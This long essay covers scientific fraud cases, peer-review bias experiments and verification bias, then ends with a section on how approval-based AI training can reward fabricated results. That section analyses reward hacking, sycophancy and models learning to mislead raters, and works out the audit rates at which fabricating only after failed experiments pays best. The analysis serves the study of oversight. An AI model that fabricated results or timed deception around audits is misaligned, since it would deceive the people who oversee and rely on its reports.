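Seth Leopold, an orthopaedic surgeon at the University of Washington, ran a much larger test with his colleagues. They invented a trial of antibiotics for patients having joint replacements or spine surgery. Every patient supposedly received a dose before the operation, and half also received antibiotics for another 24 hours. The team wrote two versions of the manuscript, one in which one treatment worked better and one in which there was no clear difference, and planted the same five errors in both.

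In one study, 238 reviewers at two journals received a manuscript that reported either a positive result or no difference. They knew that a test paper might arrive during the year, and 210 returned reviews. About 97% of those who read the positive version recommended publication, compared with 80% of those who read the no-difference version. The methods sections were identical, but reviewers of the positive version scored theirs higher, at 8.24 against 7.53. Reviewers found an average of 0.41 errors in the positive version and 0.85 in the no-difference version.

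This supports Mahoney's finding with far more reviewers. Even the more critical group missed more than four out of five errors. A fabricator benefits somewhat when reviewers like a result, but benefits much more because reviewers miss most errors whatever the result.

Reviewers' preference for positive results was clearer at one journal than at the other. Science News' *Journal bias* reports that 98% of reviewers at the first journal recommended the positive version, while 71% recommended the other version. At the second journal the figures were 97% and 90%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

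Leopold's experiment shows that reviewers prefer a clear difference to none, but a positive result is not quite the same as an expected one. Doctors disagreed about which antibiotic treatment was better, so many reviewers may have had no firm prediction. Mahoney's and Koehler's experiments are better evidence about how reviewers treat results that agree with their own views.

Malte Elson, Markus Huff and Sonja Utz found a weaker effect in *Metascience on Peer Review* (2020). They organised a psychology conference in 2015 and added an invented abstract to the real submissions. Each of 127 reviewers saw a version with either a significant or a non-significant result. The significant version scored about one point higher on a ten-point scale. The difference had a p-value of 0.039, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The organisers thought such a small bias was unlikely to have affected which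 papers the conference accepted.

Neuroskeptic, in *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?*, points out that this conference may not be typical. The abstracts had at most 300 words, so reviewers had little besides the result to judge, but the reviewers belonged to a group unusually aware of publication bias (Neuroskeptic was the keynote speaker). The few earlier experiments of this kind generally found larger effects. Elson and his colleagues planted no errors, so their study doesn't show whether the reviewers also checked the significant result less carefully.

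### Verification bias

Stapel's results also attracted little attention because the honest results around him looked tidy. The Levelt, Noort and Drenth Committees traced this tidiness to a breach of a basic rule of research, that a study should give facts that could refute a hypothesis at least as good a chance of emerging as facts that support it. They used the term *verification bias* for research procedures that suppress the facts that could refute it.

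Ordinary publication bias is less serious. There, a researcher does a sound study, gets a weak or negative result, and never gets it into a journal. With verification bias, the study does appear, but without whatever contradicted the hypothesis. The committees found hardly any publication by Stapel and his co-authors that was free of it. Their examples include the following:

- When an experiment failed, researchers repeated it with small changes and reported only the version that worked, as if it had been the only one.
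- When the experimental group did not differ from its control group, they borrowed a control group from another experiment.
- When two conditions out of three behaved as predicted, they left out the third and removed it from the theory as well.
- They dropped extreme scores that stood in the way of a significant result, but kept those that produced one.
- They used four questions from a standard set of six, and in the next experiment left out a different two.

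These practices can produce a lot of false support. If there is no real effect, a single test at the usual threshold gives a significant result 5% of the time. A researcher who makes five independent attempts and reports the best one will get a significant result 23% of the time, and with ten attempts the figure is 40%.

Reviewers and editors encouraged some of this. Co-authors told the committees that reviewers had asked them to leave out variables that did not fit the story, or conditions in which an expected effect did not appear. Some reviewers asked for pilot studies after the main experiment was over, although researchers normally run these beforehand to try out their materials. The researchers ran them and reported them as though they had come first.

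Mahoney's experiment suggests that an author might go along with such requests because reviewers want clean data. Two of his groups read a version with ambiguous results. Their recommendations averaged 0.5 and 1.4, lower even than the 1.8 for a clear result that contradicted the reviewers' views. Interpreting the ambiguous results for or against behaviourism in the discussion section made little difference.

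Selective reporting changes the Bayesian example considerably. Suppose that in every hundred authors, 20 of the 94 ordinary ones try each experiment up to three times and report only a success. If each attempt has an even chance of success, they confirm a hypothesis with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. After six confirmations out of six, the probabilities are as follows.

| Kind of author | Probability before | Chance of six out of six | Probability after |
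|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, reports everything | 74% | 1.6% | 9% |
| Ordinary, reports selectively | 20% | 45% | 66% |
| Brilliant | 5% | 53% | 20% |
| Fabricator | 1% | 74% | 5% |

The author's record is the same as before, but the probability of fabrication is now 5% instead of 15%. If half of all authors report selectively, it falls to about 3%. In a field where nearly everyone's published hypotheses are confirmed, a perfect record is not unusual, so it is weak evidence of fraud. Stapel's colleagues had seen many tidy articles by people who had collected real data, and they judged his articles by comparison with those.

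According to the committees, researchers who tried and failed to repeat Stapel's experiments concluded that they lacked his skill, so they took evidence against his results as further evidence of his talent. When systematic replications failed, the failures stayed unknown because nobody could publish them.

The committees did not judge social psychology as a whole, but other evidence suggests that published results elsewhere are often too tidy as well. When researchers repeated 274 published claims from several disciplines, about 55% again gave a significant result in the same direction. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the repeats. Selective reporting and chance can produce this drop, so fraud may explain little of it.

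### When the invented finding was surprising

Several of the invented findings were startling, which seems to contradict the argument. Few people would have expected meat to make people selfish, and nobody had seen a plastic lose all electrical resistance. Journals are also supposed to like novelty. If surprising results attract scrutiny, these papers should have been checked more closely than most.

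The evidence that reviewers reward novelty is mixed. Leopold's experiment could not separate novelty from a positive result, because both of his manuscripts compared the same treatments, although Science News described his finding as a preference for novelty. Elson and his colleagues tested originality directly by presenting the invented study either as original research or as a repetition of earlier work, and found no difference in the scores.

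People may also want surprising results in general but distrust a particular one. A reviewer who saw Mahoney's manuscript without results wrote that it would merit publication only if the rewarded children got worse, the outcome that contradicted behaviourism. The reviewers who received that outcome gave the manuscript poor marks. Masnick and Zimmerman's readers found a result more obvious when it confirmed their prediction, but also more interesting and important.

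Reviewers also tend to object to different things, which makes controversial findings harder to publish. Mahoney's reviewers hardly agreed on the quality of the methods. *Does the Need for Agreement Among Reviewers Inhibit the Publication of Controversial Findings?* cites research in which two reviews of the same paper typically had no criticism in common. It warns that editors who insist on agreement would keep controversial findings out of print. An author who wants to please several reviewers is safer with a new topic and an outcome that none of them will dispute.

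Stapel's work largely followed that pattern. The argument therefore holds only if "fit" means agreement with the theory and methods an evaluator already accepts. A result that fits in this sense can still surprise the public, and even other specialists.

One way to tell whether a result fits in this sense is to ask whether the evaluator would have looked for a mistake if it had come out the other way. Stapel's expected results pass this test, because by his own account he blamed the experiment whenever it failed to support the theory.

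Results that people hope for can also be checked less. If Schön had reported that his plastic stayed an ordinary conductor, physicists could have blamed a poor insulating film. If Hwang's eggs had produced no stem cells, biologists could have blamed his technique. Neither failure would have shown that the goal was impossible, so people who hoped for success could easily explain a failure and had less reason to question a success. This is a reconstruction, because nobody saw how they would have reacted to these failures.

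The switching Schön reported in his molecular transistors did not fit what physicists knew about such short gaps between electrodes, and some of them objected. His plastic superconductor drew less criticism. But the molecular papers also came out later, when other laboratories had already struggled with his methods, so the poor fit may not fully explain the difference.

The argument also applies mainly to checks people make before they rely on a result. Other laboratories test important claims such as Schön's further when they try to build on them.

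### When trust is reasonable

If fraud is rare, it is reasonable to trust most authors most of the time. Suppose an investigator screens 1,000 authors, ten of whom are fabricators, with a test that catches eight of the ten and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. The test will flag eight fabricators and about 50 others, so roughly six out of seven suspects will be innocent of fabrication and will have to spend time clearing their names.

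Repeating everyone's experiments would be more reliable than trusting their results, but it would take far more money and time. Davis-Stober, Ioannidis and colleagues (2025), in *How can we make sound replication decisions*, call replication indispensable but note that money and researchers' time are quite limited. A laboratory that repeats every result before using it will have little time for other work. Trust also makes collaboration possible. Even the Stapel committees, who had seen how badly trust could fail, called mutual trust essential to science and warned against organised distrust and excessive bureaucracy.

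This is a good reason not to treat every author as a suspect, but a weaker reason to ignore an unusual record, because the low average rate of fraud no longer applies once an evaluator knows more about an author. In the three-way example, about 150 of every 1,000 authors with six confirmations out of six are fabricators. The same test would flag about 120 of them and 43 others, so most of the flagged authors would now be fabricators.

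Fabrication can also do a lot of damage even if it is rare. One fabricator can publish dozens of papers, as Stapel did, and others then waste years trying to build on them. If nobody checks, fabrication becomes more attractive and may stop being rare.

Selective reporting weakens even the targeted check. If 20% of authors report selectively, as in the four-way example, screening 1,000 authors with perfect records would flag about 44 fabricators and 47 others. An investigator would have about as much reason to believe a flagged author as to suspect them of fabrication.

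## How prestige and publicity stopped the doubts that arose

Some people around Stapel, Schön and Hwang became suspicious months or years before anyone opened an investigation. Most of them found an innocent explanation or decided they could not prove anything. A few told a senior colleague, who did nothing.

### Suspicious data taken as a sign of talent

Stapel's colleagues often said his data were too good to be true, and most of them meant it as praise. According to *Dutch 'Lord of the Data' Forged Dozens of Studies (UPDATE)* (2011), the investigators wrote in their interim report that the remark "was a heartfelt compliment to his skill and creativity". Statisticians later used the same feature of the data as evidence against him.

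Some people meant the remark literally, including a few doctoral students in Groningen and two professors in Tilburg. They could use it to mention a doubt without accusing anybody, and a listener who admired Stapel would hear a compliment. It is hard to tell now how many people meant it literally, because the investigators collected these remarks after the fraud was public, when anyone who had kept quiet about a real doubt had a reason to remember it as admiration.

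The Levelt, Noort and Drenth Committees thought that people are slow to suspect someone they admire and look for other explanations first. Stapel had long been admired, and in Amsterdam he was known as a "Golden Boy". When Groningen appointed him in 2000, the selection committee put forward no other candidate. He had a doctorate with distinction, a European prize for young researchers and an impressive list of publications from the 1990s. The Drenth Committee later found evidence of fraud in seven papers from those years, so the reputation that led colleagues to excuse odd results may have come partly from earlier misreporting.

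Stapel's reputation was also greater than his influence on other researchers. The Levelt Committee found that his work was cited no more than the average for his Tilburg group, and probably less. Callaway reports in *Massive Fraud Uncovered in Work by Social Psychologist* that Miles Hewstone, an Oxford psychologist, was editing a new edition of a textbook when the scandal broke and found no reference to Stapel in 15 chapters. Colleagues admired Stapel for his prizes, grants and articles in leading journals, but few had tested his findings by using them in their own research.

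Those who did try to repeat his experiments and failed often blamed their own lack of skill. Physicists who failed with Schön's methods could do the same. Someone whose insulating film kept breaking down could easily suppose that Schön was more skilled, or that the coating machine in Konstanz had some useful quirk. CBS News reported that Schön published far faster than many of his colleagues and that some peers speculated he could one day be nominated for a Nobel Prize.

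This was a reasonable first guess, because making thin films depends on details of cleaning, temperature and timing that a published paper leaves out. But once people treat a failed repetition as a sign of the original author's skill, no number of further failures will make them suspect fraud. They can test the guess only by watching the author make a working device or by measuring one he has made, and no co-author had done this for Schön's most important results.

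### A serious charge and slight evidence

One doctoral student at Groningen joked with friends about the data and also told a close colleague of Stapel about doubts over their quality. The student did not go to the faculty's confidential adviser for doctoral students. Fraud was such a serious charge that strong evidence seemed necessary to take it further, and the student had only a suspicion, so the matter ended there. The Noort Committee found the episode remarkable, but could not learn enough about the conversation to say that it should have led to an investigation.

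Requiring strong proof before finding someone guilty protects innocent people from losing their careers because of a rumour. At Groningen, this standard also prevented the much smaller step of checking the data. The best evidence was in the files that student assistants had typed in before Stapel changed them. An inquiry could have collected these files, which a doctoral student could hardly do alone, but nobody would start one without already having that evidence.

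Weak suspicions are also more useful when combined. Suppose three people each notice a different warning sign about a colleague, and each sign is four times as likely if the colleague is fabricating data as it is otherwise. If each person initially puts the probability of fabrication at 5%, each ends up at about 17% and probably says nothing. If the signs are independent, someone who heard about all three would multiply the initial odds of 1 to 19 by 4 × 4 × 4, which gives a probability of about 77%. A confidential adviser can combine reports in this way, but only if people report suspicions they cannot prove.

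### Questions treated as distrust

Many of Stapel's doctoral students at Tilburg considered him a personal friend. They visited his home, had dinner with him and went to the theatre together. But when they asked critical questions, he made clear that he took this as a lack of trust. One student who kept asking for raw data was accused of "calling his capacities and experience as a renowned professor into question", according to Times Higher Education's *Black hole at heart of star's collapse* (2011). By persisting, the student risked losing the goodwill of the person who decided whether the dissertation succeeded.

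Stapel could also threaten people's job prospects. When a research master's student found suspicious patterns in the data, he told her that anyone who wanted to be hired there had to show they could finish something and should simply write up the results. Another time, he saw boxes of completed questionnaires in the room of a doctoral student from a different group and wanted her to throw them away. When she replied that she had to keep them for five years, he said this was unnecessary and that anyone who wanted to commit fraud would manage it anyway.

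The Levelt Committee concluded that Stapel had misused his position to silence students. He told the committee that he did not recognise himself in the picture of a manipulator. The students' accounts are more convincing, because several independently described being silenced.

The official route for complaints was not much use either. The rules of the Dutch national body for research integrity barred deans and university board members from serving as a university's confidential adviser, but Tilburg had given the job to its rector, one of the most powerful people in the university. The Levelt Committee thought it obvious that a student would not go to him without solid proof.

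Staff could also see how much the university's board favoured Stapel. Around the time of his appointment, the board granted him allowances so unusual for his own faculty that the money had to go through the economics faculty. Nobody checked his expense claims in the normal way, although there was reason to. A later review of the faculty's finances found that he had hardly ever been called to account. Oversight did not improve when he became dean in September 2010.

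About six young researchers at Tilburg voiced doubts about Stapel during his last year there. They turned to academic staff they knew, who were easier to approach than the rector but had their own relationships with Stapel. Psychology staff received three reports in 2010 and 2011, and the first two had no effect. The Levelt Committee said Stapel's almost untouchable position may have played a part. Twice during his last year, fellow professors became suspicious of data he had supplied but did not follow up.

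The third report succeeded even though Stapel was by then dean and more powerful than ever. The three whistleblowers had prepared it for months. The earlier reports might also have succeeded if they had been prepared as thoroughly or made to someone else. The committee thought the three had shown more courage and alertness than the professors.

The Levelt Committee found that, even after Stapel's dismissal, his old faculty had not completely stopped helping him and very confidential information was still being passed on. The university's board had begun investigating this by the time the final report appeared.

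### Employers, co-authors and a country with something to lose

Stapel was dean, so a professor who questioned him risked a conflict with the dean. Schön's co-authors had more to lose, because their names were on his papers. The investigating committee cleared them of misconduct but wrote that they had implicitly endorsed his work, according to CBS News.

Bell Labs also had a stake in the results. Its parent company, Lucent, cut tens of thousands of jobs in 2001, and Schön's discoveries were welcome news. There is little evidence that managers ignored the problems with his work for this reason. They knew of some problems by autumn 2001 and attributed them to sloppiness, which is much more common than fraud. They may have been protecting a star researcher or simply made a misjudgement.

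The decisive complaint, about the matching figures, came in spring 2002. Two of the physicists behind it, Lydia Sohn of Princeton and Paul McEuen of Cornell, did not work for Lucent and could compare the figures in published papers. Managers had an interest in Schön's success, but the evidence was clear enough that they appointed an outside committee within weeks.

Bell Labs promised afterwards to encourage more internal discussion and review before publication and to clarify supervisors' responsibilities. Its spokesman, Saswato Das, said that the scientific community had an honour code "that assumes honest and ethical representation of one's work". Under such a code, a colleague's request to see the original measurements seems like an accusation.

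Much of South Korea had a stake in Hwang's success. The government named him its first "Supreme Scientist" in June 2005. That October, President Roh Moo-hyun attended the opening of an international stem-cell centre based on Hwang's work. Roh's science adviser had co-authored the 2004 paper.

The first public doubts concerned the eggs. In May 2004 *Nature* reported that a doctoral student in the laboratory had said she was one of the donors. She then withdrew the statement and blamed her poor English, and Hwang denied that any of his staff had donated. The doubts about the data began with a former member of his team, who wrote in June 2005 to *PD Notebook*, an investigative programme on the Korean broadcaster MBC. Its reporters obtained cell samples and had their DNA tested.

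MBC's first programme on Hwang, on 22 November 2005, dealt mainly with the egg donations, and many viewers were furious. Supporters held candlelit protests outside MBC, nearly all the programme's advertisers withdrew, and many women offered to donate eggs. On 4 December a rival news channel, YTN, reported that the programme's journalists had improperly pressured a young member of Hwang's team. MBC apologised and soon took the programme off the air.

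The complaint about the journalists had some basis, since they had misled the researcher to make him talk. But their methods did not affect whether the cells matched the patients. For some days the public argument was mostly about the journalists' conduct, and MBC held back its DNA results, which later proved correct.

Public support had made it risky to doubt Hwang openly, but his fame and the controversy also drew in far more people who were willing to check his papers. In early December, anonymous contributors to a Korean website for biologists showed that *Science* had published duplicated photographs, and others noticed that some of the DNA traces were suspiciously alike. They needed only the published paper and its supplement. Because they were anonymous, neither Hwang's supporters nor their own employers could easily punish them. Seoul National University opened its investigation a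 little over three weeks after the first programme.

### The same manuscript under two names

These cases cannot show how much difference a famous name makes, because nobody knows how colleagues would have treated the same results from a little-known researcher. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, tested this with a real manuscript. Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2002, wrote it with Sabiou Inoua, one of his former doctoral students. Smith had more than 54,000 citations on Google Scholar and Inoua had 42, according to *Reviewers award higher marks when a paper’s author is famous*.

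Smith and Inoua submitted the paper to the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance*. Each invitation to review it named only Smith, only Inoua or no author. 821 researchers agreed to review it. Of those whose invitation named Smith, 38.5% accepted, a higher share than in the other groups.

The name made a much larger difference to what reviewers recommended:

| Author shown to the reviewer | Share recommending rejection |
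|---|---|
| Smith, the Nobel laureate | 23% |
| Nobody | 48% |
| Inoua, the little-known researcher | 65% |

Smith's name therefore lowered the rejection rate by 25 percentage points compared with the anonymous version, and Inoua's name raised it by 17. Suppose an editor sends a paper to three independent reviewers and rejects it if any of them recommends rejection. At these rates, the paper would pass 46% of the time under Smith's name (0.77³), 14% without a name and 4% under Inoua's.

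A reviewer could defend some of this difference, because reviewers cannot check everything and a Nobel laureate's past work is evidence against basic mistakes in a new paper. But reviewers are supposed to judge the manuscript, which was the same in all three groups. Huber and colleagues concluded that hiding the authors' names is a minimum requirement for unbiased review.

Few authors are as famous as Smith, so the effect of a reputation like Stapel's was probably smaller. The experiment also used only one paper at one finance journal. That paper was genuine, and the published rejection rates do not show whether reviewers checked less carefully for errors when they saw Smith's name or found the same weaknesses and excused them. A fabricator would benefit either way, though a reviewer who notices a weakness may still ask about it.

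Anonymous review would have somewhat reduced the influence of Stapel's reputation on journals, but not on his students and co-authors, who had the best chance of noticing something wrong and always knew the data were his.

### A preprint with famous supporters

An unknown author can also benefit from other people's prestige. In November 2024 a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* as a preprint (a paper that no journal had yet accepted). It described what happened when a company with more than 1,000 researchers introduced an AI tool for discovering materials. According to The Decoder (2025), the preprint reported that researchers with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations.

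The Wall Street Journal covered the paper within days and photographed the student with two leading MIT economists, David Autor and the recent Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu. The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!* quotes Acemoglu calling the work "fantastic" and Autor saying "I was floored". *Nature* and *The Atlantic* covered it too. The European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service referred to it, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*.

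In January 2025 a computer scientist who knew materials science took concerns about the paper to Acemoglu and Autor, who took them to MIT. TechCrunch's *MIT disavows doctoral student paper on AI’s productivity benefits* attributes this account to The Wall Street Journal. After a confidential review, MIT announced on 16 May in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that the paper should be withdrawn from public discussion. It asked the preprint server and *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, where the student had submitted the paper, to withdraw it.

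MIT said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research, and the two economists said the same. MIT also said that the author was no longer there, and that privacy law and its own policy prevented it from disclosing the review's outcome. The public statement therefore does not establish whether anyone invented data, and the case should not be counted as a proven fabrication like Stapel's.

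The case shows how far a result can spread before anyone outside has confirmed where the data came from. In its statement, as quoted by Slashdot, MIT said it was going public because the paper was already affecting discussions and projections about AI and science, even though no journal had published it. Readers may have taken the economists' praise as a sign that someone had checked the data, but the economists didn't say that in either quoted remark.

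The doubts also had much more effect here than the early ones at Tilburg. The person who raised them was an outsider who knew the field the paper described and did not depend on the student or the economists for a job. Acemoglu and Autor had praised the work publicly and stood to be embarrassed, yet they passed the concerns on. About four months later, MIT disowned the paper.

### Prestige or lack of access

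A simpler explanation for why these frauds lasted so long is that hardly anyone could see the raw data. Without it, few people could discover that something was wrong, whether the author was famous or obscure.

Stapel's years in Amsterdam support this explanation. He was a promising junior researcher there, with little power over anyone. The Drenth Committee found that researchers in his faculty did not share data with other groups, and that supervisors and co-authors did not check the data in detail. Stapel handled his own data almost entirely alone. If he was already misreporting results then, as seems likely, he avoided detection without a dean's authority.

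Many journals required authors to sign a form promising to follow correct procedures and provide access to their data, but did not check whether authors kept the promise, which they often broke. In their interim report, the investigators also complained that psychologists were reluctant to release raw data. Mark Davies, a British psychologist, told Times Higher Education that researchers cannot simply publish confidential data without the participants' consent, though he agreed that they could arrange controlled access.

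Reviewers rarely catch fraud, as Broad and Wade reported in 1982 and Stroebe and his colleagues reported thirty years later. The lack of access to data also helps to explain this, because a reviewer without the data file has little to go on, even if the author is unknown.

But missing data cannot explain the cases in which people had already seen something suspicious. The master's student at Tilburg had found patterns in the data, and the two professors there thought the results were too good to be true. The duplicated curves in Schön's papers had been in print for months before anyone complained formally. The evidence was available, but somebody had to act on it, and that was harder when the person concerned was a dean or a possible Nobel candidate.

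The two explanations, lack of access to the data and Stapel's prestige, overlap because he used his authority to keep the raw data to himself. An ordinary lecturer who refused to name the schools where he had tested pupils would probably have faced more questions. The lack of access probably kept the number of suspicious people small, and Stapel's prestige probably made those few wait for much stronger evidence than they would have wanted against someone less important.

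Lack of access to the original data was probably a bigger obstacle than Stapel's prestige. The whistleblowers at Tilburg overcame his prestige as dean, but they needed months of observation to gather enough evidence. If they had routinely received the original questionnaires with each data file, they might have needed only a few days. They also would not have had to ask Stapel for the questionnaires, a request he could treat as an insult.

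## Why training on an evaluator's approval can favour fabricated results

The Tilburg whistleblowers could watch Stapel for months, but an evaluator who scores a research agent's report during training often has no log or data file to check it against.

### How a model learns from scores

The best-known way to train a model on approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual steps. Developers first collect people's judgements of a model's answers. They then train a second model, the reward model, to imitate those judgements, because paying people to read every answer would be too expensive. Finally, the main model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the main model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

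Developers want correct answers, but a rater with only a few minutes approves answers that look correct, and the reward model learns to predict that approval. Only the reward model's score affects the main model's training, and the main model can raise that score by being right more often or by looking right more often.

Many questions have no single answer that a program can check. For these, developers often have a language model grade each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) calls this a standard method. A rubric for a research report might require it to describe a control experiment. A grader that reads only the report will give the point whether or not anyone ran the control.

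Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of this training, in which the probability of each answer changes as follows:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

Here β measures how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose an agent's experiment has failed. Before training, the agent reports the failure 98% of the time and invents a success 2% of the time. The evaluator can't tell an invented success from a real one, so it gives an invented success a score of 1 and an honest report of failure a score of 0. If β is about 3.9, training multiplies the odds of an invented success by about 50, from 2:98 to 100:98. The agent now invents a success about half the time.

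This doesn't require any intention to deceive. The training would have made invented successes more common even if the first few were slips. But it could not have reinforced them in an agent that never invented one.

### When fabrication pays

Now suppose that the evaluator sometimes audits a report and that an audit always exposes a fabrication. An honest run gives the wanted result with probability p and earns 1, and otherwise it earns 0, so it earns p on average. A fabricated run earns 1 unless the evaluator audits it, which happens with probability a and costs the agent c. Its average is

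(1 − a) × 1 − a × c = 1 − a(1 + c).

Fabrication earns more than honesty when this is greater than p, which means when

a < (1 − p) / (1 + c).

If the experiment works 30% of the time and the penalty is as large as the reward (p = 0.3, c = 1), the threshold is 0.35, so the evaluator has to audit more than 35% of fabricated reports to make honesty the better policy. If an audit exposes a fabrication only half the time, the evaluator has to audit more than 70%. Easy experiments need much less auditing. With the same penalty, the threshold is 0.05 at p = 0.9. A heavier penalty also lowers the threshold, to 0.07 when p = 0.3 and c = 9.

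The formula assumes that the agent fabricates from the start, but it could instead run the experiment honestly and fabricate only if the experiment fails. After a failure, an honest report scores 0, so fabricating scores higher on average whenever a is below 1/(1 + c), or 0.5 in the example, however likely success was beforehand. With an audit rate of 40%, an agent that always fabricates averages 0.2, an honest one averages 0.3, and one that fabricates only after failures averages 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44. Training would favour fabricating only after failures, which is the hardest of the three policies to notice because many of the agent's successes are real.

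An evaluator who mainly audits surprising reports makes the problem worse. Suppose half of all reports are surprising, and the evaluator checks all of those but only one in fifty of the rest. The overall audit rate is 51%, which is above both thresholds. But a fabricated report that confirms the hypothesis has only a 2% chance of an audit, so its average reward is 0.96, more than three times that of an honest run. The overall rate protects against fabrication only if the evaluator chooses which reports to audit without regard to how plausible they look. Stapel's co-authors gave him the same advantage when they handed him a table of expected outcomes, because it showed him which results nobody would check.

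Training reinforces whichever attempts score higher, so an agent doesn't have to know the audit rate or do this arithmetic.

### Raters who approved more wrong answers

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary approval training makes people worse at spotting a model's mistakes. They used two small models, now several generations old. One answered questions about long stories by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote short programs.

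The team hired 35 people to judge the story answers, with three minutes per answer, and ten students to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. The evaluators could consult the story or run the program on their own tests. They didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
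|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the share of correct answers barely changed. The evaluators spent slightly more time on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they hadn't become lazier.

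The story model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, the inventions were sometimes nonsensical or unrelated to the answer, but afterwards they were more convincing. In one case the trained model supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. After training, wrong programs could also pass every test an evaluator wrote, whereas before training they typically failed the first one.

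In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later described serious problems with the story experiment. They report that the reward model never saw the story and the main model saw only the beginning, which in about 87% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Since neither model could learn which answers were right, training could reward little besides persuasive writing.

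They repeated one of the two story set-ups with the full text and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the gaming disappeared. They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators, and they ran no new training on the programming task. The texts in the programming task were also cut short, though less severely. They would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of the effect on that task.

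*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They said they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text, and that many companies cut texts short because they lack computing power.

The critics seem right that the story result is weak evidence about competent training in general, and the original paper should have mentioned the missing story. But a grader without the story is in much the same position as an evaluator who reads a research report without seeing the data, so the experiment is still relevant to such evaluations. Even there the effect may be fragile, because when Chandna and colleagues reinstated the cuts but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

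### Reward for agreeing

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, for instance by agreeing with a mistaken belief. It resembles Stapel's method more than general persuasiveness does, because the content of the answer depends on what the evaluator already thinks.

The ratings are part of the cause. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises an earlier analysis of preference data from the AI company Anthropic, which found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. It also notes that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

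Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models also favour agreement with the user. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or doubts the model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average.

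They then tested stronger selection for reward by generating several answers to each question and keeping the one with the highest score. On questions where the reward model gave agreement higher scores, the chosen answer agreed with the user's mistake more often as the number of candidates grew. On the other questions, the same selection made the answers more truthful.

Optimising for approval therefore amplifies whatever the evaluator prefers, and on most of these questions the reward models scored the correction higher. The risk lies mainly in cases where the evaluator prefers a wrong answer. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that this happens more often when the person who asked the question also rates the answers, since that person may share the mistake. If they are right, a researcher who proposes a hypothesis would be a poor choice to rate an agent's report on it,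 much like the co-authors who judged Stapel's data.

These experiments are only indirect evidence about fabrication, because agreeing with a wrong answer isn't the same as inventing data. Agreement is closer to fabrication when the user's belief is a hypothesis and the model writes the results section, since agreeing then means reporting that the results supported the hypothesis.

### Grading models and what they miss

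Replacing human raters with a grading model removes the hurry but not the problem. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the grader's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias covers anything that raises the score without improving the answer, such as length, flattery or a statement that the answer is correct. Noise averages out over many answers, but bias doesn't, so training can raise the score by increasing the bias. This is a form of reward hacking, which was already familiar from reward models. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites work from 2023 in which training against a reward model beyond a certain point made the answers worse according to a better judge.

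In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how this develops during training. They trained a small model on medical and scientific questions, with either a weak or a strong grader. Three leading models of early 2026 graded the same answers separately, and their grades played no part in the training.

The team took the criteria that the grader had just begun to credit and measured the share of these credits that all three outside models rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on the medical questions and from 63% to 75% on the scientific ones. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. A better grader therefore helped a good deal, but it still gave some undeserved credit throughout.

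Anyone who has refereed papers would recognise the graders' mistakes. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, read in claims that weren't in the answer, or accepted a statement on the right topic in place of the specific point. Each mistake accounted for about a third of the cases.

The rubrics were a further problem because about 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, while less than 9% depended on whether it was correct or left out something undesirable. Under the strong grader, the outside models preferred the trained model's medical answers on 86% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78% without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored about one point higher for completeness and 0.85 lower for factual correctness.

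These outside models could share blind spots with the graders, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each version of the training only once. But the pattern appeared in both subjects, and it suggests what could go wrong with a research report. A rubric can easily list the sample size, controls and significance test that a good report should contain, but checking that any of them exist outside the report is much harder.

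*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a case that comes closer to false reporting. During training, a model's answers increasingly included claims that they met the rubric, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation the question asked for. The grader could still give such answers high marks. When the researchers told the grader to ignore these claims and to quote the supporting text for each point, the average score on a set of training answers fell from 0.83 to 0.42. A more careful reader could catch a missing derivation by checking the text, but could not tell in the same way that a reported experiment was never run.

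Making the grading less predictable helps a little. *Rubric Dropout* removes a random part of the rubric at each training step, so the model can't rely on any single criterion. According to a stronger judge, this improved answers to new questions by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another.

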